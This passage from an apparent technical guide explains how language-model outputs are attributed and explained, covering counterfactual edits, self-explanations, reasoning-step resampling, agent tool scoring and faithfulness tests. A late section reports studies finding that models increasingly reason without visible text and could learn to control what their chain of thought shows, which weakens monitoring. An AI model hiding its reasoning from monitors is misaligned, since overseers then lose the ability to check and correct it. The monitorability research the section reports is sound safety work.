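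An AND term counts only when all of its words are present, so the three terms here add up to the score of 2. AND terms are probably the easiest to read, because they show that each word is negative alone and that the combination reverses this. The Fourier coefficients are easy to misread. For example, the −0.5 for "never" means the word raises the score on average, because the formula subtracts the coefficient when the word is present. Analysts can convert SPEX's results into AND terms before presenting them.

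Explaining a longer text takes a long list of terms. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of their full set of trees. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both AND terms and OR terms. An OR term counts when at least one of its words is present. The largest 3 to 5 percent of the terms closely reproduced a model's outputs. But one of the paper's multiple-choice questions has 13 words, including the answer options, and therefore 16,384 possible terms. Three percent of these is almost 500, which is too many for a person to read.

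The terms can also change when the wording around the question changes. Qin and colleagues made small edits to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In one case, the term for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's output stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the largest terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

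Some of this instability may come from how AND terms are calculated. A term for four words adds and subtracts 16 model outputs. If each output varies independently by a small amount, the term varies four times as much, and a term for ten words varies 32 times as much. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly because it does not amplify noise in this way. Qin and colleagues also found that terms with many words were the least stable, so a list of pairs is probably more dependable than a list of larger groups.

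A list of interactions is most useful for choosing what to test next. Checking a suspected pair takes only four prompts: the original, one without the first word, one without the second, and one without both. Like a leave-one-out effect, the result describes the prompt as written.

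## Counterfactual texts and models that explain themselves

A text can change in far more ways than the loan form, and most of the changes produce nonsense. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", and the model rejects a CV containing the sentence "As captain of the women's football team, she raised £4,000 for charity." If the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 million ways to replace just one of the sentence's twelve words with a single token.

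These changes are also discrete. A search can raise an income one pound at a time, but there is nothing halfway between "captain" and "member". It is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, as some possible edits to the sentence show.

| Edit | Words changed | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "captain", "football", "team" and "raised" become "skipper", "soccer", "squad" and "collected" | 4 | The same facts in a more casual tone |
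| "£4,000" becomes "£400" | 1 | A much smaller achievement |
| "she" becomes "he" | 1 | A different gender, but a man now captains a women's team |
| "she" and "women's" become "he" and "men's" | 2 | A different gender and a different team |

The first edit is the largest by number of words changed, even though it doesn't change the facts. Comparing embeddings would probably make it one of the smallest, but might also miss the difference between £4,000 and £400.

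The last two edits show that changing one concept may affect others. If the model invites the applicant after the final edit, the reason could be the applicant's gender or the men's team. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Beyond Accuracy* when they added demographic descriptions to medical exam questions. One of the altered questions introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The model's answer changed, but the contradiction could have caused this as easily as the man's race or sex.

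### Word searches and trained editors

The simplest way to find a counterfactual text is to replace keywords, for example "terrible" with "great", and run the model after each replacement. Every counterfactual found this way is valid, because the model has already given the new answer. Trying single words before pairs, as with yes/no features, keeps the number of changes as low as the word list allows. With 20 possible replacements for each of the twelve words in the CV sentence, this takes 240 model calls for single words and another 26,400 for pairs. But the search can't rephrase a sentence, and its results may be ungrammatical.

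Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a second language model to write more natural edits. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the explained model's gradients to find the most influential words in each training text, and hide them.
2. Train the editor to fill the gaps, given the rest of the text and its label.
3. For a new text, hide the most influential words again, but give the editor the label that the explained model should predict after the edit.
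4. Run the explained model on the editor's suggestions. Vary the share of hidden words to find a small edit that works, and continue from the best suggestions if none does.

In one example, a model read a letter whose writer planned to meet Ann at "the train station", and answered that Ann was travelling by train. To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot". A target of "by car" would have required a different edit.

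On movie reviews, MiCE always found an edit that changed the prediction, and it altered 17 percent of the words on average, compared with 36 percent when the editor was untrained. On multiple-choice questions about longer passages, it succeeded 91.5 percent of the time and altered 33 percent of the words. Ross and colleagues call the size of an edit its minimality, but they did not show that any edit was the smallest possible. MiCE uses gradients, so it isn't model-agnostic.

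*Polyjuice* (Wu et al., 2021) writes its edits without access to the explained model. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences, and users can request a type of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and choose where to make it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these edits explain a model only after someone runs the model on them and keeps those that change its prediction. In practice, users generate several candidates and filter them. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) generated 16 per text, half of them with blanks in place of words about a sensitive attribute. Polyjuice also needs pairs of original and edited texts for training, which *TIGTEC* (2023) notes don't exist for every task.

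### Edits by another language model

Newer language models can edit text without special training. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a text while keeping certain others fixed. One example is the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Replacing "but rude waiter" with "and friendly waiter" changes only the service. "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" would be a mistake, because it removes the decor and doesn't change the service.

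The aim is to estimate how much a concept affects the output, even if the decision stays the same. If a model gives a review three stars, then four after the review is edited to describe better service, the estimated effect of better service is one star. Running the model shows the effect of the edit, but not whether the edit changed the right concept. Gat and colleagues therefore compared generated edits with human-written edits of the same reviews, for 24 concept changes and five models that predicted star ratings. The table shows the average difference between the effects estimated from the two sets of edits, combining three measures of error.

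| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Existing reviews chosen by the best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Existing reviews chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits were much more accurate than matching with existing reviews, but matching was up to a thousand times faster. Averaging over ten texts helped every method. The small trained model did best, but people have to write the edits it trains on. A developer who has no human edits for comparison can train classifiers to recognize each concept and use them to discard edits that change the wrong concepts. Gat and colleagues filtered the training data for their matching method this way.

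Even a successful edit can change more than the concept it targets. When GPT-4 rewrote a tweet about feminism as if a teenage girl had written it, the result began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism cuz". A model's response to this version could depend on the slang as much as on the writer's age or gender. When GPT-4 then changed the writer's job to farmer, it also moved the incident in the tweet to a field.

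When an editor changes one fact in a text, other facts should sometimes change too. Gat and colleagues describe a patient with a severe cough, a sore throat and a reduced sense of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough on a diagnostic model, the editor should make the cough milder and keep the sore throat as it was. To measure the total effect, the editor should let the sore throat improve too. GPT-4 followed the instructions for the direct effect. For the total effect, it eased the sore throat in one of its two edits and largely ignored it in the other, which is another reason to average over several edits. The analyst needs a causal graph to write these instructions, as with causal Shapley values.

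### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Users can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The reply is easy to get and usually sounds plausible, but testing whether it gives the smallest change that would work requires knowing the nearest counterfactual, and nobody can try every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing rows of a table in words and giving each field a limited set of values. Their income data set combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education. For each of the 1,920 combinations, the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. The other two data sets, on house prices and heart disease, contain 1,600 and 1,936 combinations.

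The researchers first recorded the model's prediction for every combination. They then asked it to revise each input so that its prediction would flip. They could look up the prediction for the revised input and measure how much further the revision went than the nearest valid one. The recorded predictions came from contexts without the earlier conversation, which matters because a model that can still see its original answer may be influenced by it.

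The distance was the average change across the fields, with each change divided by the field's full range. Ages run from 17 to 96, so adding four years gives a distance of (4/79)/2, or about 0.025. Moving up one level of education gives (1/23)/2, or about 0.022. When the researchers asked for a minimal edit, they explained this formula in the prompt.

The seven models tested included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table averages the results. "Excess" is how much further the valid edits went than the nearest counterfactual, as a percentage of the largest possible distance.

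| Data set | Valid, by default | Valid, minimal edit requested | Excess, by default | Excess, minimal edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 36% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 36% | 2% |

By default, the edits were nearly always valid but often much larger than necessary. When o3 had to revise a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, 46 percent of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That edit is valid but reveals almost nothing about how large a house needs to be for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million.

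When asked for minimal edits, the models usually changed too little, and the prediction stayed the same. Across all models and data sets, they found an exact nearest counterfactual in 2.9 percent of cases by default and 14.9 percent when asked for a minimal edit. The validity figures count narrow and wide misses of the decision boundary alike, so they don't show how badly the models misjudged it, but even a narrow miss is a false claim about what would have changed the prediction.

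### Why the minimal edits failed

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the wording of their prompts had caused the poor results. They wrote 20 versions of each prompt with o3's help and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house data. No version produced edits that were both valid and minimal.

Unstable predictions can explain only a small share of the failures, at least for this model and data set. When the researchers asked Llama the income question in 50 different wordings, its predictions varied only in a narrow band near the decision boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4 percent failed under all 50 wordings.

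The strongest models' failures aren't explained by difficulty with the distance formula either. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials, and two DeepSeek reasoning models did so in more than 98 percent. Yet these models also failed to reliably produce edits that were both valid and minimal.

The model seems to lack an accurate prediction of its own behavior. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the text it writes before answering. The model often referred to the boundary of some external model and did not check whether it would change its own answer. The researchers then told it to consider at least five candidate edits and predict its own answer to each. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the valid edits overshot the nearest counterfactual by slightly more.

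A user who can rerun the model can find the boundary without relying on the model's own estimate of it. They can start from a default edit, which is probably valid, and move it back towards the original. Suppose the edit raises a person's age from 25 to 45. If the prediction changes only once in that range, the user can find the age at which it changes in about five runs by repeatedly halving the range.

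### Do larger or newer models do better?

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's size strongly affects how often it can change its own classification of a text by editing the text. The study asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text, edit it to change their classification, and classify the edited version. The tasks were judging the sentiment of movie reviews and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The table shows how often the edits changed the classification for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three types of prompt.

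| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Movie reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Inference | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Inference | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

On average, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points each time the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) doubled. But on movie reviews, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 90 percent of the time, about as often as the one with 70 billion.

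A model also needs less self-knowledge to succeed on movie reviews than to find the nearest counterfactual. In the example in Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, a movie that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any sentiment classifier would change its answer, so the model only needs to produce a typical positive review. The researchers measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. In this example, they could have tried the six edits that change only one or two of the three descriptions.

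Asking a model to identify the important words before editing them made the edits smaller in most settings, and the edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But they did not consistently change the answer more often. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of edits to movie reviews that changed the answer fell from 92 to 82 percent. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a person while describing the model less accurately.

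The benefit of size is also less clear in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar two-step prompt. When asked to change its classification of a news article's topic, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model succeeded 35 percent of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model only 29 percent. On the inference task, all four Qwen models succeeded between 61 and 67 percent of the time.

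Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, makes the model's explanations worse. The success rate for counterfactuals fell by 1.5 percent on average across six models, and some quantized models did better than their full-precision versions. In a study, 48 participants generally found explanations from the full-precision models more trustworthy and coherent. Language models asked to judge the same explanations showed little agreement with the human ratings, especially for counterfactuals.

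That finding calls for caution about Purkayastha and colleagues' study of medical questions, which relied on language models to judge whether each edit was plausible. The researchers asked six models to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a specified different answer would become correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts met all the conditions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, succeeded in 63.3 percent of its attempts. A DeepSeek model answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10 percent of its attempts, so answering correctly did not ensure that it could find a suitable change.

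In one successful case, MedGemma changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed one, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. Unchanged answers were the most common problem, at 57 percent of the failures. But the researchers chose the first alternative answer on the list as the target, and some questions may have no small change that makes that answer correct.

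These studies mostly tested older models, even those published in 2026, and their tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2025 results. Evidence on newer models comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for ordinary explanations instead of counterfactuals, then tested whether these helped other language models predict the explained model's answers to similar cases. The measure was

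gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer were less useful, even if those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behavior that an outside model can't supply.

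The same study found that between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predicting models. The smallest models had the highest rates, but among the commercial models, size was not clearly related to how useful the explanations were. Newer models can therefore give useful explanations of their behavior, but this doesn't show that they have become better at finding the smallest edit that would change their answer.

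### A self-explanation is a prediction

When a language model writes "I would have invited her if she had raised £10,000", it is predicting its own decision without having run itself on the changed CV. It generates this prediction as it does any other text, and the prediction may be wrong even if the model has no tendency to deceive. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward models for predicting how they would answer in a separate conversation.

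Ordinary explanations also imply predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. That principle implies that it would also continue straight if the men and women traded places, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

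The employer can test the claim about the CV in the same way:

1. Run the model on the original CV in ten separate conversations and count the rejections.
2. Replace £4,000 with £10,000 and run the new version ten times with the same instructions, leaving out the earlier answer and the explanation.
3. If the model now usually answers "interview", try smaller amounts to see whether the whole increase was necessary.

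If rejections fall from nine to four in ten runs, the edit has made an interview more likely, but the model still gives both answers. With so few runs, the count is also likely to vary somewhat by chance.

If £10,000 does change the decision, the explanation is valid, but money may not have been the only thing that mattered. The employer should also test the version with "he" and "men's" at the original £4,000. If that applicant gets an interview, the model's explanation left out something important. To find out whether the team or the applicant's gender changed the decision, the employer can then replace "men's football team" and "women's football team" with "football team", so that the two versions differ only in "he" and "she".

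## Explaining long answers, reasoning steps and agents

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. These steps become part of its input, so the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the steps.

Suppose a prompt asks whether £50 is enough for four tickets at £12 each. The model writes "The total is £48" and then answers "Yes". An analyst changes the price to £15. If the model starts its response again, it will probably write that the total is £60 and answer "No". If the analyst leaves "The total is £48" in place, the model may well answer "Yes" again.

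The first test measures the total effect of the price, and the second measures only its direct effect. A score based on the first test combines the effects of both routes, so it doesn't show that the price mattered because of the sum. A score based on the second test makes the price look almost irrelevant. To find out what the written steps contributed, the analyst has to score them too.

### Replacing one step of the reasoning

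Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought can leave a gap that the model would never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write a replacement and carry on from there. They score each sentence as follows:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement for the sentence.
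2. Cut the text just after the sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning from the original sentence, judging by their embeddings.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

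The sum runs over all final answers a. The share of continuations that reach answer a is p(a) with a replacement and q(a) with the original sentence. Suppose 80 percent of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 20 percent reach one particular wrong answer, but with a replacement the shares are 30 and 70 percent. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be 0 if the shares were the same. The measure has no sign, so a sentence that makes the right answer less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

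Without the third step, a sentence could seem unimportant just because the model nearly always writes it. If 90 of the 100 replacements merely reword the original, they lead to much the same answers and hide the effect of the other ten. But discarding those 90 leaves a small sample. If half of ten continuations give a certain answer, the standard error of that share is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

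They tested the method on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. From 1,000 mathematics problems, they selected ten that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. Scoring every sentence of an average solution would take about 14,400 continuations, because the set generated after one sentence can be reused as the set generated before the next. If each continuation is half as long as the solution, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to explain one answer.

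Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. Sentences that did calculations or recalled facts had less influence, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell until the thirteenth sentence, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits.

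### Why forcing an early answer gives a different result

An older way to score reasoning steps is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. A sentence counts as important if the answers change once the model has written it. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this on the same solutions, calculations scored highest of all the sentence types.

Forced answers and resampling disagree because a plan is of little use to a model that has to answer before carrying it out. In the binary example, a model forced to answer right after the thirteenth sentence has not yet done the conversion. The forced-answer method therefore credits the later calculations, although the model was likely to make them once it had chosen this approach. Forced answers show when the information needed for the answer becomes available, while resampling shows which sentences changed the course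 of the reasoning.

A low resampling score doesn't mean that a calculation was unnecessary, because the model may reach the same result in another way, or make a mistake and correct it later. Bogdan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't fully account for such alternative routes and doesn't formally examine error correction. Their choice of problems also affects the scores. If a model solves an easy problem in every continuation, all the sentences score zero, even if the model could not have solved it without writing something down.

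The researchers also measured how sentences affect one another. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence containing a plan to count the 4s in the units place made a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", 39 percentage points more likely. They compared these effects with those from attention suppression, a method that blocks the model's attention to a sentence and measures how its predictions for each later sentence change.

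The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures total effects, while attention suppression aims to isolate direct ones. Suppression also puts the model in a situation unlike its training. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is too low for either method to confirm the other's score for a particular sentence, so the finding about types of sentence is more dependable than any single score.

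Resampling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the analyst must be able to read the chain of thought and make the model continue from the middle of it, which is impossible through an interface that hides the reasoning.

### Following credit back to the prompt

Another approach scores how much each sentence depends directly on every earlier one, then follows these links back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their version CAGE. It can start from any attribution method that scores the earlier text. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest, so that the direct shares for each generated sentence add up to 1. The total share of a prompt sentence in the answer is then

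total share = direct share + Σ (direct share of g in the answer) × (total share of the prompt sentence in g)

where the sum runs over the generated sentences g that come before the answer. Suppose the sentence "The total is £48" has a direct share of 0.70 in the answer to the ticket question, and the prompt has the other 0.30.

| Prompt sentence | Direct share in the answer | Share in "The total is £48" | Total share in the answer |
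|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets cost £12 each | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Four people are going | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.40 |
| They have £50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The budget's direct share is four times the price's, but when CAGE also counts influence through the written sum, the price's share is twice the budget's.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five methods that use only direct shares. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three data sets that required several steps of reasoning. CAGE improved the faithfulness of the attributions by up to 134 percent, and by up to 40 percent on average.

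The calculation takes little compute once the direct scores are available, but it makes strong simplifications. CAGE gives no score to a sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because passing them along many links makes the totals unstable. Rescaling also makes weak dependence look the same as strong dependence, since direct scores of 0.06 and 0.02 produce the same shares as scores of 6 and 2.

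CAGE can also credit the wrong part of the prompt. If the model had written "The total is £48 and the show starts at eight", CAGE would pass some of the credit for that sentence to the part of the prompt that gave the starting time, even if the answer depended only on the total. The analyst can check a surprising score by changing the part of the prompt that received it and having the model write the whole answer again.

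### Which tools did an agent need?

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often using tools such as a calculator or a search engine. A log records which tools the agent used, but not whether the answer would have been different without them. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats each tool as a feature and calculates its Shapley value. Removing a tool is easier than removing a word, because the agent runs with a shorter list of tools. The value of a coalition of tools is how similar the agent's answer with only those tools is to its answer with all of them, as in Naudot and colleagues' experiment with symptoms.

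Horovicz tested the method on GPT-4o mini with up to eight tools, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup, Wikipedia and a music player. The expected tool scored highest in all three runs for each of nine questions. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools in another test, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07, but the expected tool came first for six of the seven questions, not all of them.

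These were easy cases, because each question had one obviously suitable tool. The removal test is also partly circular, because the method calculates its scores from the effect of removing each tool. With eight tools, an explanation takes about 130 agent runs, while leave-one-out takes nine and would probably have identified the same tools.

Horovicz suggests using the scores to decide which tools to drop, but a tool the agent needs can have the same Shapley value as one that has a backup. If a question requires both an exchange-rate lookup and a calculator, each gets half the credit. Two search engines also get half each if either could answer the question alone. Leave-one-out shows that the developer can drop one search engine without harm, but not the calculator.

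AgentSHAP scores tools using similarity to the original answer, which doesn't measure the answer's quality. If a faulty tool causes a wrong answer, removing the tool changes the answer a great deal, so the tool gets a high score. AgentSHAP also ignores the order in which the agent calls its tools.

### Which instructions does an agent need?

Developers often give agents a skill, a written procedure for a particular kind of task. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a Shapley value for each step in a skill. The method deletes some steps, leaves the others in their original order, and runs the agent on three test cases. The value of a coalition of steps is the share of test cases the agent gets right, so a step gets credit for success and not just for changing the answer.

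The researchers calculated exact values for three skills and developed BAES, a method that uses less computation because it tests only some of the versions. In the table, each version counts as three agent runs.

| Skill | Steps | Versions (exact) | Agent runs (exact) | Agent runs (BAES, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing factory schedules | 9 | 512 | 1,536 | 729 |
| Writing job-offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 900 |
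| Turning dialogue into a graph | 11 | 2,048 | 6,144 | 1,089 |

BAES saves runs by choosing versions that differ by one step from many versions already tested, because each such pair gives a marginal effect. In a trial with ten steps and 99 versions, it obtained 206 marginal effects, compared with 130 from sampled orders. With the same number of versions, its estimates were closer to the exact values than those of the other sampling methods. Liu and colleagues caution that the estimates are biased and meant for ranking steps.

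Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values made the success rate fall faster than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out or by testing each step alone. But the researchers averaged the success rate over all versions without the removed steps, including versions that also lacked most of the other steps. This averaging favors the Shapley value. The leave-one-out effect is still the better guide for cutting one step from a complete skill. With only three test cases, however, it can take only four values for a given skill, so a skill with nine or more steps will always have ties. More test cases would separate the steps better.

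The scores can still suggest what to edit. In the scheduling skill, a piece of code specifying when the agent should consider a different machine had a value of 0.116, or almost 12 percentage points of the success rate. In the offer-letter skill, a sentence explaining that a formatting problem came from spell-checking and Word's internal file structure had a value of −0.019. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions are most useful when they connect a situation to something the agent should do. This hypothesis is plausible but comes from only three skills.

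They also warn about procedures in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Removing any step makes the task fail, so a routine step that opens a file can score as highly as the step that solves the problem.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Resampling and CAGE can score only the steps that appear in the text. A model also computes inside its layers before it produces each token, and these methods can't score that computation because it contains no sentences to replace. If every sentence in a chain of thought scores zero, the analyst learns that the final answer didn't depend on which sentences the model wrote, but still doesn't know what determined the answer.

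A sentence may affect a model's answer for reasons other than its meaning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models answering without written reasoning solve more mathematics problems when the prompt repeats the problem or contains meaningless filler. The extra tokens appear to let the model do more computation. An analyst who deletes a sentence and sees accuracy fall should therefore also try replacing it with filler of the same length. If accuracy recovers, the sentence's content was probably not what helped.

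Without writing any steps, models can already solve some problems that take people several minutes. An analysis featured on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could do this for half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. It estimated that the length of problem that models could solve this way, measured in human time, had been doubling every nine months, which would bring it to nearly nine minutes a year later. These figures are rough because Claude estimated how long people would need.

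OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examined what makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Lower perplexity, which means a model predicts text better, was one factor, and some changes in architecture also helped. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although it called its measures imperfect proxies.

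Other evidence from 2026 points the same way. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects results showing that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to work without written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

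A model that can solve a problem silently may still rely on written steps when it is allowed to use them, and resampling can test this for a particular answer. But as models improve, their answers may depend less on the written steps. Tests that change the prompt and rerun the model work even when no steps are written. If a model works out the £48 silently and writes only "Yes", there is no intermediate sentence to score, but raising the ticket price to £15 will still show whether the answer depends on the price.

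## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually drives the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Faithfulness is harder to judge than plausibility, because nobody has a complete account of what drives a large language model's output. Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, they remove the features the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

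Different tests can give different results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two published measures of faithfulness to select the best explanations that language models gave for their own answers. The measures disagreed substantially, so the choice of measure changed which explanations were selected. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say which test it passed.

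The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result supports | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation | The scores are not an accident of sampling | Any error that recurs every time, such as an unsuitable reference |
| Remove the top-scored features | The model responds to these features under this removal rule | Features that back each other up, and reactions to strange inputs |
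| Predict the output for new altered inputs | The scores describe the model's behavior on inputs of this kind | Behavior on inputs altered in other ways |
| Compare with known causal effects | The method can measure or rank the effects of real changes | Differences between the test texts and the user's own |
| Check whether a reader predicts new answers better | The explanation helps that reader with those questions | Whether the help comes from facts about the model or about the task |

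### Repeating, removing and reconstructing

Repeating the calculation with newly sampled coalitions, and with newly generated answers if the model samples its output, shows how much the scores depend on chance. It can't reveal a badly chosen reference, because that affects every run in the same way.

Explanation methods often measure different things, so running a second method does not count as repeating the first. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation between them.

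A removal test takes away the features that an explanation scored highest and measures how far the model's output falls. For example, if a model rates a review 80, an analyst can remove each of two words in turn and compare the drops to see which word mattered more. The result depends on how the analyst removes the words.

| Word removed | Score after deleting it | Score after replacing it with an underscore |
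|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 50 | 70 |
| "finally" | 65 | 55 |

A leave-one-out method that deletes words ranks "superb" first, and one that replaces them with underscores ranks "finally" first. If the tester deletes each method's top word, the output falls by 30 points for the deletion method and 15 for the underscore method. If the tester replaces those words with underscores instead, the falls are 10 and 25 points. Each method does better under its own removal rule because the test repeats the measurement that produced its scores. Shapley values average over many coalitions, so this advantage is less automatic for them, but they also depend on one particular removal rule. The earlier removal tests of AgentSHAP's tools and of marginal Shapley values on loan data both had this weakness.

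A fairer comparison uses a removal rule that none of the methods used, such as asking an editor to write a natural version of the text without the word. It also needs a control in which the tester removes the same number of features at random. Some researchers also remove the features from the training data and retrain the model, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data, but they are then testing a different model.

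Testers can also use the attribution scores to predict the output for altered inputs. In the loan model, the starting score was 20, and the Shapley values were 40 for a steady job and 20 for low debt.

| Features present | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 20 | 20 |
| steady job | 60 | 50 |
| low debt | 40 | 30 |
| both | 80 | 80 |

The predictions have an R² of 0.90, compared with −0.64 for "never fails". SPEX's developers used the same measure. If the method fitted a surrogate, the altered inputs must be new, because a surrogate can match the examples it learned from and fail on others. The altered inputs should also resemble the inputs the user cares about. Predicting the output correctly when half the words are missing is weak evidence about ordinary rewordings.

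### Comparing explanations with known effects

All three of these tests use inputs with missing parts, but CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, uses pairs of complete texts. People rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest the same. Researchers can run a model on both versions to measure the effect of the change, then compare it with an explanation method's estimate. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular methods estimated these effects poorly and often did no better than a simple method that looks for a similar existing review.

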